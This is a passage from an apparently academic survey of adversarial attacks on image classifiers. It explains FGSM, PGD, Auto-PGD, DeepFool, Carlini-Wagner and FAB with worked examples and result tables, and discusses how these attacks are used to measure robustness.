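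The linear classifier for 3s and 7s misclassified only 1.6% of the original digits. For this classifier, FGSM finds the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, because the loss depends only on the score and FGSM moves the score as far as possible toward the wrong class. For the maxout networks, FGSM only approximates the worst perturbation, so the true worst-case error rate could be higher than 89.4%.

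These budgets are large by later standards. The MNIST budget of 0.25 is about 64 steps on the scale of 0 to 255, eight times the common budget of 8/255. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it was acceptable because MNIST pixels are almost all either ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits easily. The CIFAR-10 budget is not comparable with 8/255 because it applied to preprocessed values with a standard deviation of about 0.5, not to pixel values between 0 and 1. The change closest to imperceptible was 0.007, about the smallest difference an ordinary image file can store. On one ImageNet photograph, it altered the class predicted by GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time.

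Training with random noise instead of computed changes gave maxout networks little protection against FGSM. Networks trained on digits with random changes of plus or minus 0.25 still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 89.4% without the noise. The linear example suggests that this is because random changes of this size almost never shift the score as far as FGSM does, so the training images rarely include anything like the attack.

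### Why one step can miss

If the loss were linear across the budget, a larger budget would always give a stronger attack, but on ImageNet a larger budget barely helped. In "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale", Kurakin and colleagues attacked a standard Inception v3 network (a Google image classifier) with one step towards the least likely class. Accuracy fell from 78.4% to 30.8% at a budget of 2/255, and was still 29.5% at 16/255, where the step was eight times as long. The loss probably curves, so that a direction computed at the original image is no longer a good one farther away. A fading gradient is an unlikely explanation, because the gradient of a targeted loss is strong at the start of the search.

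Curvature can cause a step to overshoot. Suppose that moving $t$ steps of 1/255 in the FGSM direction changes the loss by $6t - t^2$, in arbitrary units. The slope at the start is 6, so a linear approximation predicts that using the full budget of $t = 8$ will raise the loss by 48. But the loss peaks at $t = 3$, where it has risen by 9, and at $t = 8$ it is 16 below its starting value.

More generally, if a step of length $t$ changes the loss by about $at - \tfrac{1}{2}bt^2$, with $a$ and $b$ positive, the loss increases most when $t = a/b$. *SORA* (2026), which describes a fast way to train networks on adversarial images, uses such a quadratic approximation to choose the length of a single step. In case the approximation is poor, it then draws a separate random length for each pixel value, between zero and the computed length.

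A single step can also go in the wrong direction for some pixels, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. Let two pixel values change by $a$ and $b$, measured as fractions of the budget, and let the loss change by

$$2a + b - 2ab$$

At the original image the gradient is $(2, 1)$, so FGSM raises both values fully, to $(1, 1)$, and the loss rises by 1. The best permitted change is $(1, -1)$, which raises the loss by 3. The derivative for the second value is $1 - 2a$, so it turns negative once the first value passes half the budget. An attacker who takes steps of a quarter of the budget and recomputes the gradient each time detects this sign change. The second value rises at first, then falls to $-1$, and the attacker reaches the best change after nine steps.

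*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) compared single-step and multi-step perturbations on a standard Inception v3. The two kinds pointed in quite different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.13 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

Tramèr and colleagues also found that a random change before the gradient step made the attack stronger. Their attack randomly moves every pixel value up or down by half the budget, computes the gradient there, and uses the other half for a signed step. On 10,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16/256, the standard network's error rate rose from 69.6% without the random change to 80.0% with it, even though only half the budget followed the gradient. Two gradient steps of the same length reached 86.3%. They conclude that the loss is generally less smooth right next to the original images than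 a short distance away.

The effect was much larger on an Inception v3 trained on single-step perturbations. A single gradient step caused errors on 26.6% of images without a random start and 64.8% with one. Two gradient steps without a random start caused errors on only 58.3%, so for that network a first step in a random direction worked better than one along the gradient at the original image.

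### The basic iterative method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, had already extended FGSM to many steps. Their basic iterative method starts at the original image, takes a small signed step, returns any pixel value that has moved too far to the edge of its permitted range, and repeats:

$$x^{0} = x, \qquad x^{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, c)\big)\Big)$$

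The function $\text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}$ keeps each pixel value within $\epsilon$ of the original and between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues set the step size $\alpha$ to 1 on that scale and used the smaller of $\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25\epsilon$ as the number of steps. When $\epsilon$ is 8, this gives ten steps, enough for a pixel value to reach the edge of its allowed range and move back slightly. They describe the rule as a heuristic to limit the computation the experiments required.

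"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" also tests a targeted version of the attack. ImageNet has many similar classes, so an untargeted attack may only turn one breed of sled dog into another, a result the paper calls uninteresting. The targeted version aims for the class with the lowest predicted probability on the original image, which is usually very different from the correct one.

In a large-scale study, Kurakin and colleagues ran these attacks on a standard Inception v3 that classified about 78% of the original images correctly. The table gives its accuracy under attack.

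| Attack | Budget 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Many steps away from the correct class | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The targeted attack with repeated steps kept improving as the budget grew, while the untargeted version hardly improved beyond 4/255, so small steps are not enough on their own. The untargeted attack used cross-entropy, whose gradient shrinks when the network is confident in the correct class. This may explain why about a quarter of the images were still classified correctly however large the budget.

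The finer perturbations from iterative attacks are also more fragile. Kurakin and colleagues printed perturbed images, photographed them with a phone and classified the photographs. With a budget of 16/255 and 102 randomly chosen images, the network's accuracy on FGSM images was 36.3% before printing and 36.4% afterwards. Its accuracy on images from the iterative targeted attack rose from 1.0% to 60.0%. Blur, noise and JPEG compression also undid many of the iterative perturbations. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks depend on subtle combinations of pixel values, which a printer and a camera don't reproduce exactly.

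### Projected gradient descent, line by line

Projected gradient descent (PGD) adds a random start and restarts to this loop. In the form used by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, c)\big)\Big)$$

where $\Pi$ stands for the return to the permitted set. The steps go up the loss although the name says "descent", because optimisation software usually minimises, and raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. An attacker with an L-infinity budget proceeds as follows:

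1. Add a random amount between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ to each pixel value of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move each pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction of the sign of its gradient entry.
4. If a value is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original, return it to the nearest value that isn't. This is the projection to the budget.
5. If a value is outside the valid range, set it to the nearest limit. This is the clipping.
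6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times.
7. Start again from a new random point, and count the attack as successful if any of the runs changes the predicted class.

With a budget of 8, a pixel value of 100 on the scale of 0 to 255 can range from 92 to 108. Suppose the step size is 2, the random start puts the value at 103, and its gradient entry is positive. The first two steps take it to 105 and 107. The third would take it to 109, so the projection sets it to 108, where it stays as long as the entry is positive. If changes elsewhere in the image make the entry negative, the value moves to 106 and can continue down to 92. FGSM would have moved the same value straight to 108 and left it there.

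Clipping affects only pixels whose original value is less than 8 away from 0 or 255, so it never changes this one. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that, with an L-infinity budget, steps 4 and 5 together are a single projection onto the set of images that satisfy both limits. The attacker can do them in either order.

With an L2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient divided by its length. If the total change $\delta$ is then longer than $\epsilon$, the projection multiplies it by $\epsilon/\|\delta\|_2$. Clipping afterwards can't make the change exceed $\epsilon$, because the original values are all valid and clipping only moves values closer to them.

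The random start moves the search away from the immediate surroundings of the original image, where Tramèr and colleagues found the gradient least reliable. It also makes restarts useful, since without it every run would follow the same path. Together, the steps must be large enough to move a pixel value across its permitted range. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 with a budget of 8 when they trained networks on CIFAR-10, and twenty steps for their hardest test. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, they used forty steps of 0.01 during training. They chose signed steps because the step size is easier to set when each step moves a pixel by a known amount, regardless of the gradient's size.

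Current studies still use much the same method. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) ran it on small networks for Fashion-MNIST (28 by 28 grey-scale images of clothing), using three random starts and twenty steps, each a quarter of the budget. The loss levelled off before the twentieth step.

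Durgule also compared networks that withstood the attack at substantially different rates. Their average loss curves looked similar, and the number of steps before the predicted class changed distinguished them better. The experiment is small, but it is consistent with the earlier point that the loss is only a stand-in for misclassification.

Mądry and colleagues compared attacks that take one gradient step with attacks that take many, using the same CIFAR-10 networks and a perturbation budget of 8/255. They trained two of the networks on ordinary images and two on PGD-perturbed images. The wide networks have ten times as many filters per layer as the simple ones. The table gives accuracy on the 10,000 test images.

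| Network | No attack | FGSM | Random start, then one step | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, ordinary training | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Wide, ordinary training | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Simple, trained on PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 55.9% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, trained on PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

FGSM alone causes most of the drop in accuracy on the ordinary networks, but twenty steps of PGD lower it 27 to 29 percentage points further. For the networks trained on PGD, the difference between one step and twenty is about 8 to 10 percentage points. A random start made the single step weaker on those two networks, probably because their loss is closer to linear within the budget. If so, the gradient at the original image already gives a good direction, and the random move wastes part of the budget.

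### Whether PGD finds the worst case

PGD climbs to a local maximum of the loss, but a higher one may exist elsewhere within the budget. Mądry and colleagues therefore tested how much the result depends on the starting point, both for networks with ordinary training and for networks trained on PGD perturbations. For each of five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points until the loss levelled off.

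The final losses for each image fell within a narrow range, but the maxima were far apart. The distance between two of them was close to that expected between two random points within the budget, and the angle between their perturbations was close to 90 degrees. Mądry and colleagues also measured the loss along the straight line between pairs of maxima. It was highest at the ends and dipped in the middle, which confirms that the maxima are distinct, though even there it stayed well above the loss at a random point.

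They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients will find much better maxima than PGD, and they called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. (First-order methods use the gradient but not the curvature.) The experiment supports only the narrower claim that running PGD again from another point rarely raises the loss by much. They acknowledge that it can't exclude isolated maxima with a much higher loss. All 100,000 runs also used the same method and loss function, so they can all fail for the same reason. For example, if the gradient is zero nearly everywhere within the budget, every run will end with a similar low loss.

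Two inputs can have similar losses but different predicted classes. In the three-class example from Gowal and colleagues, the cross-entropy loss is 0.71 at one maximum and 0.81 at the other, but the classifier is wrong only at the second.

The Mądry group's results on MNIST show that this matters in practice. They trained the network on PGD perturbations, and the budget is 0.3.

| Steps per run | Random starts | Accuracy |
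|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

Each increase in effort revealed more errors, and Gowal and colleagues later found still more when they ran their own searches on that group's MNIST network. Accuracy measured with PGD is therefore an upper limit on the accuracy under the worst permitted perturbation. If many runs agree, it is more plausible that the limit is close to that worst-case accuracy, but only a method that accounts for every permitted perturbation could prove it.

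### Choosing the step size automatically

Signed steps of a fixed size can keep overshooting a maximum instead of settling on it. If the loss is highest when a pixel's value is 104 and the value is now 103, steps of 2 move it back and forth between 105 and 103, never any closer to 104. An ordinary gradient step would shrink near the maximum because the gradient shrinks there, but taking the sign discards the gradient's magnitude.

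Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, express the problem as a formula. A signed step of size $\alpha$ is an ordinary gradient step in which pixel value $i$ has its own multiplier, $\alpha/|g_i|$. As $g_i$ approaches zero near a maximum, the multiplier grows without limit, whereas the usual proofs of convergence require it to decrease. Their remedy never lets a pixel's multiplier grow. They prove that the loss at the average of the images visited then approaches its maximum at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, if the loss is concave (curved downwards everywhere) within the budget. They call that assumption mild because the budget is small, but the distinct maxima that Mądry and colleagues found are evidence against it, because a concave function can't dip between two maxima. Their experiments measure success on networks other than the one attacked, so they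 don't show how much the oscillation hinders an attacker with white-box access.

Croce and Hein had addressed the same problem in 2020 with Auto-PGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD they used to compare losses. They identified two more weaknesses of a fixed step size. The loss stops rising after a few steps unless the step size is extremely small, so a test with 1,000 steps may be little stronger than one with far fewer. The method also doesn't take into account whether the loss is still rising.

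Auto-PGD starts with a step of $2\epsilon$, the full width of the permitted range. In the pixel example this is a step of 16, so the value goes from 103 straight to 108 if its gradient entry is positive. Early in the run, the search therefore makes large jumps across the permitted set. To keep some of the previous direction, each new move is three quarters of the ordinary projected step plus one quarter of the previous move:

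$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + 0.75\,(z^{t+1} - x^{t}) + 0.25\,(x^{t} - x^{t-1})\Big)$$

$z^{t+1}$ is the image that plain PGD would produce next. If the example pixel is at 108 and its gradient entry is negative, plain PGD would move it to 92. Auto-PGD would move it by $0.75 \times (-16) + 0.25 \times 5 = -10.75$, to 97.25.

At certain checkpoints the algorithm decides whether to halve the step. With a total of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the decisions become more frequent as the run goes on. The algorithm halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

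- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At the first checkpoint, this means 16 or fewer of the 22.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The second condition detects cycles, in which most steps raise the loss but an occasional large drop cancels the gains. After each halving, the search returns to the image with the highest loss so far, so that the smaller steps explore the area around it. The attacker chooses only the total number of steps. A larger total lengthens the early phase of large steps, and Croce and Hein found that the loss then rises more slowly but ends higher.

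Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on the same 43 networks they used to compare losses. The six versions used three step sizes ($\epsilon/10$, $\epsilon/4$ and $2\epsilon$), each with and without momentum. Auto-PGD did better than the best of the six on 32 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the logit margin and 35 with the difference of logits ratio. The best of the six could be a different version for each network, which makes this a demanding comparison.

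On average, Auto-PGD improves only modestly on the strongest single fixed-step version, which used steps of $\epsilon/4$ and the term for the previous move. That version left average robust accuracies of 54.84%, 50.42% and 50.47% with the three losses, and Auto-PGD lowered these by 0.84, 0.96 and 1.94 percentage points. Replacing cross-entropy with the ratio in Auto-PGD lowered accuracy by 5.47 points, so on these networks the choice of loss mattered more than the step rule. Auto-PGD's main practical benefit is that nobody has to tune the step size for each new network, which removes a common cause of overestimated robustness.

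Auto-PGD is part of AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled as a minimum test for new defences. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still uses AutoAttack results as its baseline for worst-case performance. Auto-PGD did worse than a fixed step mainly on networks where the extreme step of $2\epsilon$ worked best throughout. Croce and Hein attribute this to defences that make the gradient misleading, so that smaller steps along it don't help.

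## Finding the smallest perturbation that changes the class

With a fixed budget, an attacker learns only whether some perturbation of that size changes the class. At a budget of 8/255, an image 1/255 from the decision boundary and an image 7/255 from it both count as vulnerable. An attacker who instead minimises the perturbation learns the size of the smallest one that worked for each image, which estimates the image's distance to the nearest decision boundary.

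Croce and Hein (2019) note in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that computing the exact distance to the decision boundary is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in reasonable time for large networks. Researchers therefore rely on approximate searches. These can overestimate the distance, because they may miss a nearer part of the boundary, but they never underestimate it, because any perturbation they return does change the class.

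### The L-BFGS search

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest L2 change that moves an image $x$ into a chosen class $t$. They replaced the condition on the class, which has no useful gradient, with a penalty:

$$\min_\delta \; \lambda \|\delta\|_2 + L(x+\delta, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

Here $L(x+\delta, t)$ is the loss for the target class $t$. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" minimises the sum with box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose method that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients and uses it to choose each step. The box constraint keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1.

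The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily the minimisation penalises changes to the image. If it is too high, the search stops before the image reaches class $t$, and if it is too low, the search lowers the loss further than necessary and changes the image too much. Szegedy and colleagues therefore used a line search, repeating the minimisation with different constants. With the formula as printed, the best constant is the largest one that still produces class $t$. (They wrote that it is the smallest, which would be right if the constant multiplied the loss.) This procedure would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex, but for neural networks it gives only an approximation.

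The table gives the average change per pixel that reduced accuracy on the MNIST training images to zero. Multiplying by 28 gives the average L2 length.

| Classifier | Test error | Average change per pixel | L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak penalty on large weights | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, medium penalty | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear, very strong penalty | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
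| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder features with a softmax classifier | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

The strongest penalty more than doubled the distance from the images to the linear classifier's boundary, but the classifier then misclassified one in five test digits. The two ordinary networks were far more accurate than any of the linear classifiers, yet their boundaries were about as close to the images as those of the linear classifier with the weakest penalty.

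### DeepFool and the distance to a hyperplane

The L-BFGS search is slow because it solves a series of minimisation problems for each image. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) instead repeatedly applies a formula that is exact for linear classifiers.

Take a linear classifier that separates two classes by the sign of $f(x) = \langle w, x \rangle + b$. Its decision boundary is a hyperplane, the flat surface on which the score is zero. A change $\delta$ alters the score by $\langle w, \delta \rangle$, so it reaches the boundary when $\langle w, \delta \rangle = -f(x)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $|\langle w, \delta \rangle|$ is at most $\|w\|_2 \|\delta\|_2$, and no change shorter than $|f(x)|/\|w\|_2$ can be enough. A change along $w$ has exactly that length:

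$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2}$$

With more than two classes, each rival class has its own boundary with the predicted class $c$. For rival $i$, the score is the logit difference $z_i - z_c$, and the difference between the two logits' gradients takes the place of $w$:

$$d_i = \frac{|z_i - z_c|}{\|\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_c\|_2}$$

DeepFool computes the distance from the image to the boundary with each rival class, then moves the image to the nearest boundary. Suppose an image has two pixel values and two rival classes, B and C.

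| | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|
| Logits behind the predicted class | 1 | 0.6 |
| Gradient difference | (3, 4) | (1, 0) |
| Length of the gradient difference | 5 | 1 |
| Distance to the boundary | 1/5 = 0.2 | 0.6/1 = 0.6 |

C has the higher score, but its score gains on the predicted class so slowly that its boundary is three times as far away. The step therefore goes towards B:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{25}\,(3, 4) = (0.12,\ 0.16)$$

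The perturbation's length is 0.2. The first pixel adds $3 \times 0.12 = 0.36$ to B's relative score and the second adds $4 \times 0.16 = 0.64$, which together close the gap of 1. C is still 0.48 behind.

An attack that takes small steps to increase the logit margin would start towards C, because C is the leading wrong class. After it had moved 0.2 in that direction, B's logit would equal C's, and the attack would turn towards B. It would cross the boundary about 0.26 from the original image, although a perturbation of 0.2 is enough to change the class.

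The step is exact only if the logits are linear. For a real network, DeepFool recomputes the logits and gradients at the new image and steps to the nearest boundary of the new linear approximation, repeating this until the class changes. With two classes, this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero.

Suppose that moving a distance $s$ along the gradient leaves the predicted class ahead by $1 - 2s + \tfrac{1}{2}s^2$. The slope at the start is $-2$, so the first step goes to $s = 0.5$, where the lead is 0.125. The next step goes to about 0.583, where the lead is 0.003. The boundary is at 0.586, and each further step gets closer without crossing it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the total change by 1.02, which here moves the image from 0.583 to 0.595, just past the boundary.

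The experiments usually needed fewer than three steps. The table gives the average L2 length of the change as a fraction of the image's L2 length, and the time per image.

| Network | DeepFool | L-BFGS | FGSM | DeepFool time | L-BFGS time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.11 s | over 4 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.13 | 0.22 s | over 7 s |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 | 1.1 s | over 50 s |
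| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | not tested | 0.047 | 0.8 s (on a graphics card) | not tested |

DeepFool's changes are only slightly smaller than those from L-BFGS, so its main advantage is speed. The comparison with FGSM is less informative because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one FGSM perturbation size for all images, large enough to change 90% of the predictions, so most images were changed more than necessary. FGSM is also designed for the L-infinity norm, while the table reports L2 norms. DeepFool has an L-infinity version, which divides the logit difference by the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Compared with that version, FGSM's changes were about two to three times as large.

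### The Carlini–Wagner L2 attack

DeepFool trades some accuracy for speed. Each step is the shortest from the current image, but the steps together need not be the shortest route from the original. Carlini and Wagner went back to minimising a combined objective and spent much more computation on it. With $f$ as their targeted version of the logit margin, they minimise

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + \mu\, f(x')$$

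where $x'$ is the perturbed image and $\mu$ is a positive constant, which they call $c$. Past the boundary $f$ is zero, so only the size of the change still counts.

The perturbed image also has to stay valid. Simply clipping pixel values after each step interferes with optimisers that carry over part of the previous step. Putting the clipping inside the objective creates flat regions, because a pixel value pushed far above 1 has no gradient to bring it back. Carlini and Wagner avoid both problems with a change of variables:

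$$x'_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(v_i) + 1\big)$$

The hyperbolic tangent lies between $-1$ and 1, so $x'_i$ lies between 0 and 1 for any $v_i$, and the search can adjust $v$ freely. A value of $v_i = 0$ gives a mid-grey pixel of 0.5, $v_i = 1$ gives 0.88, and larger values approach 1. In the paper's MNIST comparison, the change of variables made little difference. With the logit difference and random targets, the average perturbation size was 3.47 with the change of variables and 3.41 with clipping after each step.

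The constant $\mu$ matters more. In the linear example with classes B and C, a change of length $d$ towards B leaves B's score $1 - 5d$ below that of the original class. Until it reaches the boundary, the attack minimises $d^2 + \mu(1 - 5d)$, which is smallest at $d = 2.5\mu$. With $\mu = 0.04$, the search stops at 0.1, halfway to the boundary, and the attack fails. With $\mu = 0.08$, it reaches the boundary at 0.2. Any larger constant gives the same answer, because going past the boundary only increases $d^2$.

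On a real network, if the constant is too large, the size of the change has little effect on the early steps, and the search can settle far from the nearest boundary. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that constants below 0.1 rarely worked, while constants above 1 always worked but gave larger changes. They use binary search to find the smallest constant that succeeds, raising it after a failure and lowering it after a success. The smallest successful constant gave a change within 5% of the best over all constants in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

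The search takes a lot of computation. For each image and target, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 constants and ran 10,000 steps of Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, for each constant, making 200,000 gradient computations in total. Most of these added little, since 1,000 steps usually got within 5% of the final result. Carlini and Wagner say their attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and L-infinity attacks, though none took more than a few minutes per image.

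Carlini and Wagner compared their L2 attack with DeepFool on 1,000 images from each dataset. They either chose the target class at random or tried every target (on ImageNet, a random sample of 100) and took the easiest or hardest. Every attack in the table succeeded on every image, except where marked "failed".

| Network | DeepFool, any wrong class | Carlini–Wagner, easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
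|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| MNIST, defensively distilled | failed | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, defensively distilled | failed | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

On CIFAR-10, reaching the hardest target class took a smaller average change than DeepFool needed to reach any wrong class. The averages for the easiest target are probably a little lower than the change needed for correctly classified images, because the CIFAR-10 network misclassified about a fifth of the unperturbed test images, and those need no change.

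Defensive distillation seemed to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. A developer trains one network with its logits divided by a constant, the temperature, and uses its output probabilities as labels to train a second network in the same way. The second network then runs without the division, so its logits are very large. Carlini and Wagner found that, with a temperature of 100, the absolute values of its ten logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. The gradients of its probabilities rounded to zero, so L-BFGS and DeepFool, which relied on those gradients, failed.

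The Carlini–Wagner attack uses logits and succeeded on every image. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "added almost no value" and say their L2 attack performs slightly worse against it. That is fair for MNIST, where the average perturbation size for random targets rose by a quarter. On CIFAR-10 it rose by about 80%, so the distilled network's boundaries may have been farther from the images. However, raising the distillation temperature didn't help on MNIST, where the correlation between temperature and average perturbation size was $-0.05$ across networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100.

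The L-infinity norm needs a different method because it depends only on the largest change. If one pixel value has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, a gradient step on the norm lowers only the first, so the search can keep swapping the two without making progress. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold and lower the threshold by 10% each time all changes fall below it.

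For random targets, Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack needed average L-infinity changes of 0.16 on MNIST and 0.013 on CIFAR-10. The basic iterative method, run at several budgets to find the smallest that worked, needed 0.19 and 0.014. The improvement is much smaller than for L2, and the iterative method did better on the easiest CIFAR-10 target. Carlini and Wagner also say they can give an ImageNet photograph any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of 1/255. Their averages support this for untargeted attacks, which needed 0.004, but random targets needed 0.006, or about 1.5/255.

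### Moving along the boundary

Suppose the predicted class's score exceeds another class's by $1 - s - s^2$ after the image moves a distance $s$. The initial slope is $-1$, so DeepFool's linear approximation puts the boundary at $s = 1$. DeepFool moves there and stops because the class has changed, although the actual boundary is at $s \approx 0.618$. Croce and Hein's fast adaptive boundary (FAB) attack uses the same linear approximation but keeps searching for a smaller perturbation after the class first changes.

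Whenever FAB finds a misclassified image, it saves the image if it is the closest so far, then moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues from there. In the example, it moves back to 0.9, where a new linear approximation puts the boundary at about 0.65. That image is misclassified too, so FAB moves back to 0.58, and the next approximation leads to 0.619. The example leaves out a small overshoot that FAB adds to each step. After the last iteration, FAB interpolates between the original and the closest misclassified image three times, looking for a point nearer the boundary.

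FAB also keeps each step close to the original image. It finds the points on the approximate boundary nearest to the current image and to the original, then moves to a weighted average of the two points. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the original's point gets at most 10% of the weight, because the linear approximation is only reliable near the current image.

The projections account for the limits on pixel values. In the example with classes B and C, suppose the second pixel value is 0.9, so it can rise by only 0.1. DeepFool's change of (0.12, 0.16) is then clipped to (0.12, 0.10), which leaves B 0.24 behind. FAB directly computes the shortest valid change, (0.20, 0.10).

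Each FAB iteration takes two forward passes through the network and one backward pass to compute the gradients. As in DeepFool, multiplying all logits by a constant doesn't change the steps, because the constant cancels when the logit difference is divided by the length of its gradient. Croce and Hein tested this on a published CIFAR-10 network, with perturbations limited to 8/255. The network's accuracy was 90.2% under PGD with cross-entropy and 0.3% under FAB.

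They also compared the attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five L2 budgets each. Average robust accuracy was 56.1% under DeepFool, 45.1% under Carlini–Wagner, 44.9% under PGD with 100 restarts and 36.4% under FAB with 10 restarts. With L-infinity budgets, FAB and PGD were about equal, at 46.2% and 46.1%. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into a few broad ones, PGD was slightly stronger than FAB in both norms.

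FAB covers every perturbation budget in one run, whereas PGD needs a separate run for each. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, FAB with 10 restarts took 1,209 seconds, Carlini–Wagner took 3,691, and PGD with 100 restarts took 31,900 for five budgets. Part of the difference between FAB and PGD comes from the number of restarts, since FAB with 100 restarts took 12,093 seconds.

Croce and Hein avoid computing a gradient for each of ImageNet's thousand classes at every step by using a version that targets one alternative class per run, starting with the second most likely.

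In *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) also search along the boundary. They argue that speed matters as much as the size of the change, because adversarial training needs a fast attack. Their boundary projection method reaches the boundary quickly, then uses its remaining steps to reduce the change while staying on the boundary.

### How far off a measured distance can be

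In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) compared the usual attacks with one that exploits the structure of ReLU networks. These networks are built from units that replace negative values with zero, so they divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear within each. Inside one region, finding the smallest change that alters the class is a convex problem, which a computer can solve efficiently. There are far too many regions to check, so the attack samples points near the closest misclassified image found so far and solves the problem in each new region it finds. On MNIST it checked up to 500 regions from each of five starting points.

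The table gives accuracy on 500 MNIST test images. A lower figure means that the attack found smaller changes.

| Training | L2 budget | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | PGD, 10,000 restarts | Linear regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 58.6% | 47.4% | 47.2% | 47.4% |
| On L2 perturbations | 2.0 | 79.0% | 70.6% | 67.2% | 68.0% |
| On L-infinity perturbations | 2.0 | 91.8% | 64.4% | 53.6% | 3.2% |

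For the ordinary network, the three stronger attacks agree closely, which makes their result more credible. DeepFool's result is about 11 points off. For the network trained on L-infinity perturbations, almost no images lie farther than 2.0 from the boundary, but DeepFool's result implies that more than 90% do. Running the Carlini–Wagner attack for ten times as many steps only lowered its estimate from 65.2% to 64.4%. Such large failures were not typical, and on CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner was on average slightly better than the linear-region attack.

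These errors affect studies that use DeepFool to measure distance. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) tracked the average distance between 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images and the decision boundary while a network trained. This distance rose sharply after the first pass through the training data and then fell, even while the test error was still improving. Misclassified images were closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. When images perturbed with PGD replaced half of the training images, the average distance stayed much higher than with ordinary training, and on MNIST it was nearly twice as high.

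The comparison between the two kinds of training is the less certain result. DeepFool overestimated distances most on a network trained with L-infinity perturbations, and Mickisch and colleagues also used that kind of training. Part of the apparent gain in distance may therefore come from DeepFool missing smaller perturbations. Mickisch and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates should be checked with stronger attacks.

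### Just past the boundary or deep inside the wrong class

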